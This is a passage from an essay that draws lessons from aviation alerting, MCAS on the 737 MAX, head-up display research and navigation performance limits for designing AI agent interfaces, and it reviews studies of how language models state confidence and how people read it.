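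Meanwhile, the same reading activated MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that Boeing had added to improve the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack. MCAS could act on one sensor alone. The first time, it moved the horizontal part of the tail for nine or ten seconds to push the nose down. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. A wheel beside the pilots turned as the tail moved, but no alert identified MCAS as the cause. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS moved the tail more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements.

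A different crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight, with the same fault. They noticed that the tail was moving by itself, and the captain switched off its electric motor, which stopped MCAS. They completed three checklists and flew on to their destination. The crew had handled the emergency successfully, but the captain's report to an engineer after landing was still a list of symptoms: the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light from another system.

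The Ethiopian crew also appear to have switched off the motor, but the tail was already in a nose-down position, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. Judging by the flight data, the motor was on again about half a minute before the crash. The tail then moved automatically once more, and the nose dropped.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. In a simulator, engineers moved the tail as MCAS would and had pilots assess the result. But they did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement, so the pilots did not have to deal with a shaking control column or disagreeing instruments.

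In line with FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and act immediately to correct it. It rated the hazard as "major", two levels below catastrophic. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately allowed for the effect of several alerts at once. The crews of the two accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight all reacted differently, and none as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB added that it was not analysing the pilots' actions in the accidents.

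Its seven recommendations to the FAA were mainly about testing and diagnosis. Manufacturers should consider every alert a failure could produce when they assume pilots will respond correctly, and the FAA should develop better methods for checking such assumptions. Airliners should also have diagnostic tools that direct pilots to the most important action. Researchers for the FAA had already called for better diagnostic tools in 1996.

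AI developers could easily repeat Boeing's mistake. A company might show users one clear message, "the agent has edited a file outside the project", and find that nearly all of them stop the agent. That would be weak evidence of what they would do if the message arrived among thirty test failures. A better test would introduce a fault and let the system produce all the alerts it normally would.

In November 2020 the FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again with new software. MCAS now compares the two sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots see an alert if the sensors disagree. The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. From 27 December 2022, the act barred the FAA from certifying a new type of airliner unless the alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew prioritise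 their actions.

Two versions of the 737 MAX were still awaiting certification as that deadline approached, and their older alerting systems did not meet the standard. Congress exempted aircraft whose makers had applied for certification before the Act became law, but required further safety changes to the MAX, including a way to silence a false stall warning. The FAA lists its 2010 alerting guidance as active. The Act requires alerting systems to help the crew prioritize, which is valuable, but it does not specifically require an alert to name the underlying fault.

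### What grouping by cause requires

The FAA uses the term "umbrella message" for a single alert that replaces several alerts with a common cause. For example, a pilot might see "Engine Shutdown" instead of separate messages about the generator, hydraulic pump and air supply that the engine normally drives. A "collector message" replaces related alerts that don't share a cause, such as "DOORS" when several doors are open. Collector messages are also useful when a combination of failures needs its own procedure. Losing two hydraulic systems requires different steps from losing one, so the crew should see only the procedure for losing both.

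To write an umbrella message, a designer must list the possible failures in advance and know which other alerts each one will produce. The aircraft must also detect the original failure reliably. Otherwise it may group the alerts under the wrong cause or hide an unrelated one.

Flight 32 shows the limits of such a list. A message about the No. 2 engine could have covered the equipment that engine drove, but not the left-wing brakes or the No. 1 engine's controls, which do not depend on the No. 2 engine in the aircraft's normal design. They failed because metal fragments happened to cut their wires, and the ATSB found that the damage went beyond the model in the official certification guidance. If ECAM had treated every later fault as a normal consequence of an engine failure, it might have hidden the damage that the crew most needed to know about.

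Grouping alerts would have been much more practical on the 737 MAX. Boeing's engineers could have traced which systems used the angle-of-attack reading and which alerts a false value would set off. The pilots could then have received a single message that the sensors disagreed, that the stall warning, airspeed and altitude might be wrong, and that MCAS might move the tail. This might not have saved either flight, but it would have given the crews a cause to work from.

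Some of an AI agent's failures are similarly easy to trace. A developer knows which tests need the test server, so ordinary software can report "test server unavailable: 40 tests could not run". There is no comparable list of faults inside the language model. If the model misunderstands "expired", it might cause a rejected refund, a failed test and a strange change to a customer's account, and nobody will have written a rule that connects them.

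A language model could also read the alerts and suggest a common cause, even for combinations that no designer had foreseen. On flight 32 the pilots had to do that work themselves. But the suggestion would be a guess, and if it were wrong and the interface had hidden the original alerts, the operator would be left with misleading information. It would be safer to label the suggested cause as a guess and show it above the alerts, with the most serious ones still visible.

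## Head-up displays and AI overlays built on the same idea

A pilot who looks down to check the airspeed stops looking at the runway. A head-up display avoids this by showing flight readings on a sheet of glass between the pilot and the windshield, so the pilot sees them against the outside view. Some software designers want AI tools to work similarly, by marking the user's work directly instead of commenting on it in a chat.

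The idea is attractive for operators who already have too much to read. But in experiments since 1980, some people looking straight through a head-up display have missed objects as large as an airliner.

### How the symbols stay on the runway

A head-up display projects symbols onto a glass plate called the combiner, which reflects them towards the pilot and lets the outside view through. Before the light from each symbol reaches the combiner, lenses make it parallel, or collimated, so the symbols appear to be very far away. The pilot can therefore look from the symbols to the runway without refocusing, but would have to refocus when looking up from an instrument panel about a metre away.

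Collimation also keeps the symbols in line with the outside world when the pilot's head moves. Suppose someone painted a mark on ordinary glass 50 cm from the pilot's eyes, so that it covered the centre of a runway 1 km away. If the pilot's head moved 2 cm to one side, the mark would appear to slide across the ground by about:

2 cm × (1,000 m ÷ 0.5 m) = 40 m

That is nearly the full width of many airline runways. A collimated symbol stays in the same direction when the pilot's head moves, so it still appears on the runway.

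However, the beam of parallel light is narrow, so the pilot sees the symbols only from inside the eye box, a space the designer places around the design eye position. A pilot who slumps can still read an ordinary panel but may lose sight of part or all of a head-up display.

Some symbols match something outside the aircraft and move with it. Long's (1994) thesis on head-up displays, *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention*, calls these conformal. One example is a runway outline that the pilot follows through cloud and that the real runway fills once it comes into view. An airspeed reading is non-conformal because nothing outside corresponds to the number. In software, a red line under a misspelt word is conformal in this sense, while a confidence score at the top of the document is not.

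Head-up displays generally help pilots fly more accurately, but they usually show only one colour, so designers cannot use red for warnings and amber for cautions. *Pilots' Reactions to Different Types of Alerts When Using Head-Up Displays* (2024), an Airbus A320 simulator study, lists the single colour among the features that might affect how pilots respond to alerts.

### Weiser, Litt and the copilot

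The argument for building AI tools this way goes back to 1992, when some researchers hoped to create "interface agents", software assistants that would know a user's habits as a butler does. Mark Weiser, who ran the computer science laboratory at Xerox PARC, argued against such agents at the MIT Media Lab. Weiser (1996) recalled in *Open House* that the speakers were introduced by an actor dressed as a butler, who was fun up to a point but also distracting and intrusive.

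The slides for Weiser's 1992 talk, *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?*, compare two ways of helping a pilot avoid a collision. An agent would act like a copilot and call out "collision, collision, go right and down". Weiser preferred a cockpit that continuously showed the surrounding airspace in the background, so that the pilot would avoid other aircraft as naturally as people avoid walking into walls. He argued that people are most effective when they are absorbed in what they are doing, and that an assistant keeps pulling their attention back to the computer. He wanted people to use computers without noticing them, as they use their eyes and hands.

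Weiser also acknowledged problems with this position, including that a good butler is hard to notice too and that an agent may be the better model for filtering information. The second point matters to AI operators because choosing which of forty error messages a developer should see first is a filtering problem.

Airliners now have something like both of Weiser's alternatives. Their collision avoidance system shows nearby traffic on a display and, if a collision is close, also tells the pilots aloud to climb or descend. Background awareness is probably better most of the time, but a pilot with twenty seconds left to avoid a collision needs an instruction.

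*Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs* (Litt, 2025) revived the argument for current AI tools, using the head-up display (HUD) as an illustration. One example is spellcheck, which underlines a writer's mistakes rather than discussing them, giving the writer what Litt calls a new sense. The other comes from programming. Instead of asking an agent to fix a bug, Litt used AI to build a custom debugger, a window showing what a program was doing as it ran. Litt found that it also revealed problems and opportunities beyond the original bug.

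In the payment-card example, a debugger like this might list some test cards with their expiry dates and show whether the new code accepted each one. A developer would then see that the code had rejected a card that was valid until the end of the month, even if the agent's summary didn't include how it had interpreted "expired".

The debugger is a separate window, so it resembles an instrument panel more than a head-up display. Like spellcheck, though, it shows the person the work itself rather than an agent's account of it. The AI may have made mistakes in building the debugger, but the developer can check it with a card whose correct result is obvious, much as a technician tests an altimeter against a known pressure.

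Litt does not think this approach is always better. Routine, predictable work may suit a copilot, just as pilots let the autopilot fly straight and level. But if a plane hits a flock of birds and has to land in the Hudson River, the pilot needs good instruments. This division seems sensible, but the operator still has to notice when the routine has ended, which Bainbridge thought people did badly after long periods of monitoring.

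Sloan (2025), in *Eyeballs, not assistants*, also praised Weiser's slides, writing that one page was clearer and more accurate than every pitch for AI agents put together. But these arguments rest on examples, and the research on actual head-up displays is less encouraging.

### The airliner on the runway

Fischer, Haines and Price (1980), in *Cognitive Issues in Head-Up Displays*, had eight airline pilots land a simulated Boeing 727 in poor visibility, turbulence and changing winds. Each pilot flew 18 approaches with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments. They followed the correct path more accurately with the head-up display. But when another aircraft unexpectedly blocked the runway, they took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the head-up display and 1.75 seconds without it. Two pilots never saw the obstruction when using the head-up display.

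This famous result rests on very little data. According to Long, an experimenter pointed out the obstruction to two pilots, which left only four valid trials with the head-up display and two without. The comparison was also uneven. Close to the ground, the head-up display gave the most accurate guidance available, but pilots with conventional instruments were better off looking outside, which gave them a reason to find the runway sooner.

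Long ran a larger and fairer test with 32 pilots, many of them less experienced than airline crews. The symbols had the same format and optical distance throughout, but appeared either over the runway scene or 13° below it. On the last of 36 approaches, a large airliner taxied onto the runway. The pilots were slower to abandon the landing when the symbols were over the scene. Long excluded one pilot who had expected the airliner and six who said they had not aborted as soon as they saw it, so the result comes from 25 pilots who each saw the event once.

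Long describes an earlier simulator experiment in which Larish and Wickens also found that pilots responded more slowly to a blocked runway when using a head-up display. Their follow-up with a more realistic simulator found no statistically reliable difference. A flight-test company told Long that in real approaches, pilots with a head-up display had noticed a blocked runway sooner than the pilots beside them, who had none. The company kept the details private, so it is unclear whether the two pilots had the same duties. Long suggested that symbols and scenery may be harder to tell apart in a simulator, where a computer draws both.

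Symbols on a head-up display can hold the pilot's attention at the expense of the outside scene, a problem NASA researchers call attention capture. In their research review, *Head-Up Displays and Attention Capture*, Prinzel and Risser (2004) write that head-up displays have significantly improved safety but that several accidents have shown their drawbacks.

Pilots can still look away from a display that captures their attention. When Fischer and colleagues made the display point to one side of the real runway, seven of the eight pilots abandoned it and steered by what they saw outside. They had been looking for a runway and found it, but they had not been looking for an airliner parked on it. Larish and Wickens similarly found that pilots using a head-up display responded faster to an expected warning but slower to an unexpected one.

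An AI overlay could have the same weakness. Suppose a tool highlights code that may fail a payment test. A developer may get very good at checking the highlighted lines but miss an unmarked line that sends card numbers to a log file.

Placing information closer to where a person is looking can worsen performance. Foyle, Dowell and Hooey (2001), in *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology*, asked 32 young men to fly a simulated aircraft along a winding path of markers while holding an altitude of 100 feet. With the altitude reading directly over the path, they held their altitude better than with no reading but followed the path less accurately. When the researchers moved the reading about 8° away, the loss of accuracy on the path disappeared and the altitude benefit remained almost as large. The researchers suggested that moving the eyes may remind people to switch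 their attention. The participants were not necessarily pilots, and the display was a desktop monitor, but the result is a reason not to put every message in the centre of the screen.

A more recent study, *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025), tested the question in a real car. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard had 24 people follow another car at 35 mph on a closed road while reading text messages aloud from a head-up display. The drivers also had to report when the car ahead showed a brake light, or when they saw a child-sized mannequin or a small wooden target beside the road.

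The drivers missed or responded late to 60 of 576 events, and only five of these happened when there was no message to read. The rate was about 3% without a message, 10% with one line of text and 15% with three lines, although the difference between one line and three was not statistically significant.

Eye-tracking showed that drivers looked directly at the object in 33 of the events they missed completely. In 29 of these, the object was the brake light, which was almost straight ahead. Nobody completely missed the mannequin. Drivers could therefore miss a signal even in their primary field of view, and what the object was seems to have mattered more than where it was.

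The study did not compare the head-up display with a phone or a dashboard screen, so it does not show that the display was worse than either. It also counted glances as short as a tenth of a second as "looks". Most importantly, the text messages had nothing to do with the road. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard think this helps explain the misses, and cite two studies in which boxes drawn around pedestrians or braking cars made drivers less likely to overlook them.

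### A bar beside a video

An overlay can also show how uncertain a machine is. For *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024), Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues put people in a driving simulator with a car that drove itself but might need them to take over. The drivers watched videos on a head-up display, and the researchers tracked their eyes while trying three ways of reporting the car's uncertainty:

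- a bar beside the video that showed the uncertainty continuously
- interruptions that paused the video when the situation became uncertain
- the bar and the interruptions together

With interruptions, drivers divided their attention between the video and the road, and more so when they also had the bar. But the bar alone did harm, because drivers seemed to find it distracting and ignored its cue to check the road. The designs did not differ significantly in how much of the video drivers remembered, and drivers rated them equally usable.

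This is evidence against relying on a permanent uncertainty gauge, which would be easy to add to an AI agent's window. It is weaker evidence against overlays, because the bar did not point to anything on the road. A driver who saw the uncertainty rise still had to work out whether the cause was a cyclist, a faded lane marking or something else. The experiment measured where people looked, and the researchers say more work is needed to find out whether drivers would take over more safely.

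Later studies examine the question in other settings. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) looks at how an automated vehicle can communicate its confidence to pedestrians, and *Uncertain Pointer* (2026) looks at how augmented reality can show that it is unclear which object a user means to select. The driver's problem is closer to an AI operator's, because both are responsible for a machine while doing something else.

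### Highlighting doubtful code

An overlay on code can place a signal much more precisely. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, asked 30 programmers at a large technology company to correct three short programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model. Each programmer saw a different kind of highlighting on each program and had up to ten minutes per task.

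One version had no highlights. Another highlighted tokens that the model had given a probability below about 0.69. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model produces one at a time. The third version highlighted the tokens that a programmer was most likely to edit. To find these, the researchers had given each program to six other programmers and recorded which tokens at least four of them changed. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same amount of code.

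| | No highlights | Low model probability | Likely to need an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with highlighting based on model probability, but only marginally faster than with no highlighting. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. Many programmers also ran out of time, which makes the averages harder to interpret.

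The highlights based on model probability gave no measurable benefit because probability did not reliably identify mistakes. A new variable can have many good names, so the model gives each one a low probability. The model can also give a high probability to something wrong, and the highlights missed several obvious errors, such as a keyword that does not exist in the programming language. One programmer ignored the highlights because there were so many of them, and another found them less useful because they fell on code that was already right.

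When the tokens likely to be edited were highlighted, programmers left 35% of them unchanged, compared with 54% when nothing was highlighted. Highlighting low-probability tokens made almost no difference, so the programmers were not simply changing whatever the tool marked.

The programmers were less careful about code without highlights. Several assumed it was correct, and one said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". In one task, the program contained an unnecessary zero and also failed to handle a special case. The highlighting marked the zero but could not mark the missing code for the special case. Three of the nine programmers with these highlights fixed the zero and submitted the program without handling the special case. Similar numbers in the other groups made the same mistake, so the highlighting may not have caused it.

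The successful version was also close to a best case, because the researchers had watched other people correct the same programs. A developer with new code would need a general model that predicts edits, perhaps trained on records of how programmers change AI-written code. Operators most need help with the mistakes that people never notice, but such a model would learn nothing about them, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out.

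Codex predates today's coding agents, which write far more code and rarely invent keywords. An agent that has misunderstood "expired" may write a hundred lines that are each reasonable given the misunderstanding. Highlighting one of those lines would not help much, and highlighting them all would help even less.

### What a signal can attach to

Overlays seem to work best when each signal marks something the person can already see. In Long's experiment, once the runway was in view, placing the symbols over the scene helped pilots keep to their path when the symbols included the runway outline, but not when they used a conventional course indicator. The boxes around pedestrians and the highlights on likely edits also marked the thing that needed attention, while the text messages and the uncertainty bar did not.

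Some head-up displays draw a tunnel in the sky for the pilot to fly through, an exception that supports the same rule. The tunnel moves with the outside view as a conformal symbol does, but it doesn't correspond to a real object. According to de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, earlier research found that the tunnel appeared to make pilots more likely to miss unexpected events.

An interface for a coding agent could, for example, mark changed lines that no test has run, or changed files that the developer never mentioned. Ordinary software can identify both, so these marks would not depend on the agent's opinion of its own work. But developers who approve a change after reading only the summary will not see the marks, just as a pilot whose eyes are outside the eye box does not see the symbols.

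Other parts of an agent's work leave nothing for an overlay to mark. A deleted customer record is no longer there to highlight, and a test the agent forgot to run has no result. For these, the cockpit's fixed list of expected checks is a better model than the head-up display.

An agent that recommends a hotel is a harder case. Software could underline the doubtful words in the agent's answer, much as spellcheck underlines misspellings. But spellcheck marks the document the writer is working on, while these underlines would mark the agent's description of a hotel that the user cannot see.

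## How a language model says how sure it is

An AI agent that recommends a hotel might add that it is 90% sure the hotel has parking. The user cannot see the hotel, so the figure helps only if they know what it measures and how often the agent is right when it gives such a figure. The navigation display in a cockpit is a close counterpart. It compares the uncertainty in the aircraft's position with the amount the route allows.

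### A position error with a limit

Some routes and approaches require aircraft to navigate to a set accuracy, called required navigation performance (RNP). *Section 2. Performance-Based Navigation (PBN) and Area Navigation (RNAV)*, from the FAA's manual for pilots, describes the RNP number as the sideways accuracy, in nautical miles, that aircraft on the route should achieve at least 95% of the time. The FAA's guidance for operators gives values of 10 or 4 for some ocean routes, 1 for arrivals, and 0.3 (about 560 metres) for the final part of certain approaches.

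In flight, the navigation computer calculates actual navigation performance (ANP), which measures how uncertain its position estimate is. The FAA defines ANP as a statistical indication, not an estimate of the actual error, which nobody on board can measure. According to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, if ANP exceeds the required navigation performance (RNP) for longer than a set time, the amber message "UNABLE REQD NAV PERF–RNP" appears on the pilots' map. Garmin's *Required Navigation Performance (RNP)* describes a similar message and an RNP value that also turns amber.

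Suppose an aircraft is arriving at an airport with an RNP of 1 and an ANP of 0.1. It loses some satellite signals, and ANP rises to 0.4. The crew don't need to act yet, because ANP is still below RNP. But on the final approach RNP drops to 0.3, so an ANP of 0.4 triggers the alert. The aircraft may still be exactly on course. The alert means only that the system's estimate of its position is too uncertain for this part of the flight. The crew then follow the procedure for losing RNP capability, which may mean abandoning the approach.

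This works well for three reasons. Position error is a distance, so engineers can test the system against surveyed positions. The route sets the limit, so pilots don't have to decide whether 0.4 is good enough. The crew also have a procedure to follow when the alert appears.

Even so, ANP covers only part of total navigation error, which the FAA divides into errors in the estimated position, the steering, and the path stored in the computer. The automatic monitor covers the estimated position. Pilots watch the steering error on a separate display and normally keep it within half the RNP value. Checks on the navigation database keep the path error negligible.

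"90% sure the hotel has parking" can at least be checked. "90% sure the payment change is correct" is much vaguer, because the developer and the agent may mean different things by "correct". Neither figure comes with a limit or a procedure.

### Getting a figure out of a model

Developers can get a confidence figure from a language model by using the probabilities it assigns to words, checking how often its answers to the same question agree, or asking it to state one.

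A language model gives a probability to each token it might produce next. For a multiple-choice question, a developer can read the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to one. If they are 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, for a total of 0.80, the model's confidence in A is 0.40 ÷ 0.80, or 50%. For an open question, the developer can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true". These probabilities are not available for many commercial models. In longer answers, the probabilities also reflect choices of wording, so they were a poor guide to mistakes in Codex's programs.

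A developer can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree. If six answers out of eight give the same hotel, the confidence is 75%. This takes eight times as much computation as asking once, and it misses any error that the model makes every time, such as relying on the same outdated web page.

Asking the model for a number or phrase takes little compute and works with any model, but researchers disagree about what stated confidence measures. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) considers whether it simply reflects the token probabilities or comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer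 or decline to give one than of whether the answer was right. Suitably adjusted token probabilities followed correctness more closely. In one model, Gemma 4, changing the internal activity linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model declined to answer.

If that holds generally, "90% sure" means something closer to "ready to answer" than "right nine times in ten". But in *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence at the end of a long web search separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did, and usually better than agreement did. The results may differ because Kumaran studied answers to individual questions, while Li and colleagues measured probabilities across whole steps of an agent's work, where many of the words have little to do with the final answer.

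### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. Researchers often measure it with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |confidence − accuracy|

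Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. Suppose a hotel agent gives 100 answers:

| Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 30 | 70% | 18 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 20 | 50% | 11 | 55% | 0.05 |

ECE = (0.5 × 0.15) + (0.3 × 0.10) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.115

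The agent's confidence is therefore off by about 11 or 12 percentage points on average. The formula counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally, and the result can change if a researcher draws the groups differently.

The agent was right 69 times out of 100. If it had stated 69% for every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but the user would not have known which answers to check. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An agent that always stated 69% would score 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and a perfect score is 1. The agent in the table scores about 0.64.

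Discrimination probably matters more to an operator than calibration, because poor calibration is easier to fix. If a developer has enough past results to know that answers marked "95%" are right 80% of the time, the interface can show 80% instead. This correction leaves the answers in the same order, so it cannot help the operator tell good answers from bad ones.

### How well current models do

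Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, show how far the two measures can diverge. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve, and then try to solve them. On the 87 problems that were valid and still open, its average stated chance of success was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Solving nine open problems is a remarkable mathematical result, but the model's forecasts were far too optimistic, with an ECE of 0.51.

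Yet the model's confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the scores to choose where to start, but not to predict how many problems the model would solve. The way the problems were selected probably exaggerated the model's overconfidence, since a model that picks the problems it rates most highly will tend to pick ones it has overrated.

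Models do better on ordinary questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been somewhere on a certain day. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, who scored 0.105. One volunteer is weak evidence about people in general. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25%.

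Finding facts in a folder of documents is closer to an agent's work. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models from six companies 41 questions about invented financial records, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence for all 123 answers, but only 83% of them were right. On questions that needed five linked look-ups, two-thirds were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same documents. Its answers in the 90–100% range averaged 94.5% confidence, and 94.8% of them were right.

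Sánchez's grading software marked some right answers wrong because of their wording, such as a date written in a different format, so the real gaps are probably smaller. But Sánchez found that wrong answers given with high confidence remained common under every scoring method.

### What readers make of it

A model's good calibration helps readers only if they can tell how confident the model is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people and three models: GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Participants did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers took from token probabilities.

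People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' internal confidence had an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

Other participants saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations were typically 115 words and the short ones 34. Both the phrases and the length strongly affected people's estimates. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An agent that writes three paragraphs to justify a hotel recommendation may therefore make it more convincing without helping the user judge it.

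When the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and people were better at picking out errors. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because few of them knew enough to correct a wrong answer. A developer who can run a test or ask a colleague may get more use from the same warning.

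*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on exactly half the questions, and they could also use its links or search the internet. For some participants, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", or an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but".

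| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with no hedges. They also made people less willing to use the system in future.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges apparently helped by making people more careful about an unreliable system. People with no AI did at least as well. With a system that was right 95% of the time, random hedges might waste people's time or push them away from correct answers.

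A 2026 experiment separates doubt in general from doubt in the right place. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) showed 210 people a model's reply to an instruction to place a puzzle piece, and asked how likely it was that the piece was correct. The last column below shows how many more points, on average, people gave to correct placements than to wrong ones:

| What people saw | Average rating out of 100 | Correct minus wrong |
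|---|---|---|
| Generic message | 77.6 | −0.1 |
| More detailed message | 67.3 | 16.8 |
| Hedged message | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| The puzzle board | 53.7 | 26.6 |
| Message hedged by the model itself | 61.5 | 8.8 |

The model's own hedges made people more doubtful but were much less helpful for telling which placements to doubt. Seeing the board worked about as well as the best hedging, which supports showing operators the work whenever they can judge it. The comparison with the model's own hedges was exploratory and added only 42 participants.

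### A number, a phrase, a colour or silence

Suppose an agent is 70% confident in a hotel booking, and its confidence figures have been about right in the past. The interface could show "70%" or "I'm fairly sure", colour the booking amber, or show nothing about confidence unless it falls below a set threshold.

A number is precise, and a user can compare it with other numbers or weigh it against the consequences of a mistake. But Kim and colleagues note that people, including experts, often misinterpret numbers and charts about uncertainty. A number also looks equally precise whether or not anyone has checked it against past results.

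Phrases are easier to take in, but small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people did so 4% of the time when the answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These figures are all multiples of four, so each may be based on as few as 25 responses. Even so, a developer would be wise to choose three or four phrases, tie each to a range of measured accuracy, and stop the model from using others. Cockpit messages use fixed wording for a similar purpose.

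A colour band is quick to read, which suits a list of forty bookings. But it hides differences within each band, and it needs sensible boundaries. Amber works for RNP because passing the limit has a definite consequence. If 70% is amber only because a designer split the scale into equal parts, the user still has to work out what to do.

Silence reduces clutter the most. It suits a system whose low scores catch most of its errors, and Sánchez's results show how much that varies between models. In a second version of the test, irrelevant documents surrounded the ones the model needed. If an interface had flagged only answers with confidence below 90%, the results would have been:

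| | GPT-5.6-sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 5 of 123 | 37 of 118 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 4 of 26 | 14 of 23 |
| Wrong answers with no flag | 22 | 9 |

A user of GPT-5.6-sol would rarely see a flag and could usually believe it, but most of the errors would go unflagged. Fable 5 would flag more than half of the errors and also raise 23 false alarms. The grading problem affects these counts too, but is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

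The case for showing less is that people have limited attention and often use confidence figures badly. In the driving simulator, a permanent uncertainty bar distracted drivers without getting them to check the road. People would soon stop noticing a figure that nearly always reads 98%.

Systems should show more of their uncertainty, on this view, because users cannot consider it otherwise. A 10% chance of error may be fine for a restaurant suggestion but unacceptable for a refund to thousands of customers, and the developer who sets the threshold may not know which case applies. Kim and colleagues also cite experiments in which people performed better when they saw an AI system's numerical confidence, and thought more analytically when they saw its uncertainty as a chart.

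As a compromise, a language model could work like the navigation display, warning the user only when its uncertainty exceeds a limit set for the task and showing the figure on request. A company could require more certainty for refunds than for restaurant suggestions, much as an approach requires more accuracy than an ocean crossing. But the company would have to test the model's figures on both kinds of work before relying on them.

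### One figure for a long task

A single answer is either right or wrong, but an agent's task may have dozens of steps, and it is often unclear whether a particular step is "correct" because long tasks usually have many valid routes. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that confidence at each step should mean the chance that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far.

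A task that needs 20 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, would succeed about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). This calculation rarely fits real agents, because they can abandon a failing approach and try another. Li and colleagues studied five models doing web research and answering expert-level questions. On the hardest set of web searches, 87% of runs included at least one change of direction.

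Those changes make early confidence nearly useless. Halfway through a run, no measure that Li and colleagues tested had an average AUROC above 0.60. Stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85 at the end, after the agent had settled on an answer. They therefore recommend using the final figure to decide whether to start again, instead of interrupting the agent partway through. A live confidence gauge would be of very little use to an operator for most of the run.

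Even the final confidence figure may be unreliable for other kinds of work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then had a second agent built on the same model review each result. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers put the chance of success at 73% on average, but only 35% of the attempts succeeded. The AUROC for the three models was between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Web research may be easier to judge because an agent can compare its answer with the clues in the question, whereas these reviewers could read the code but not run the tests.

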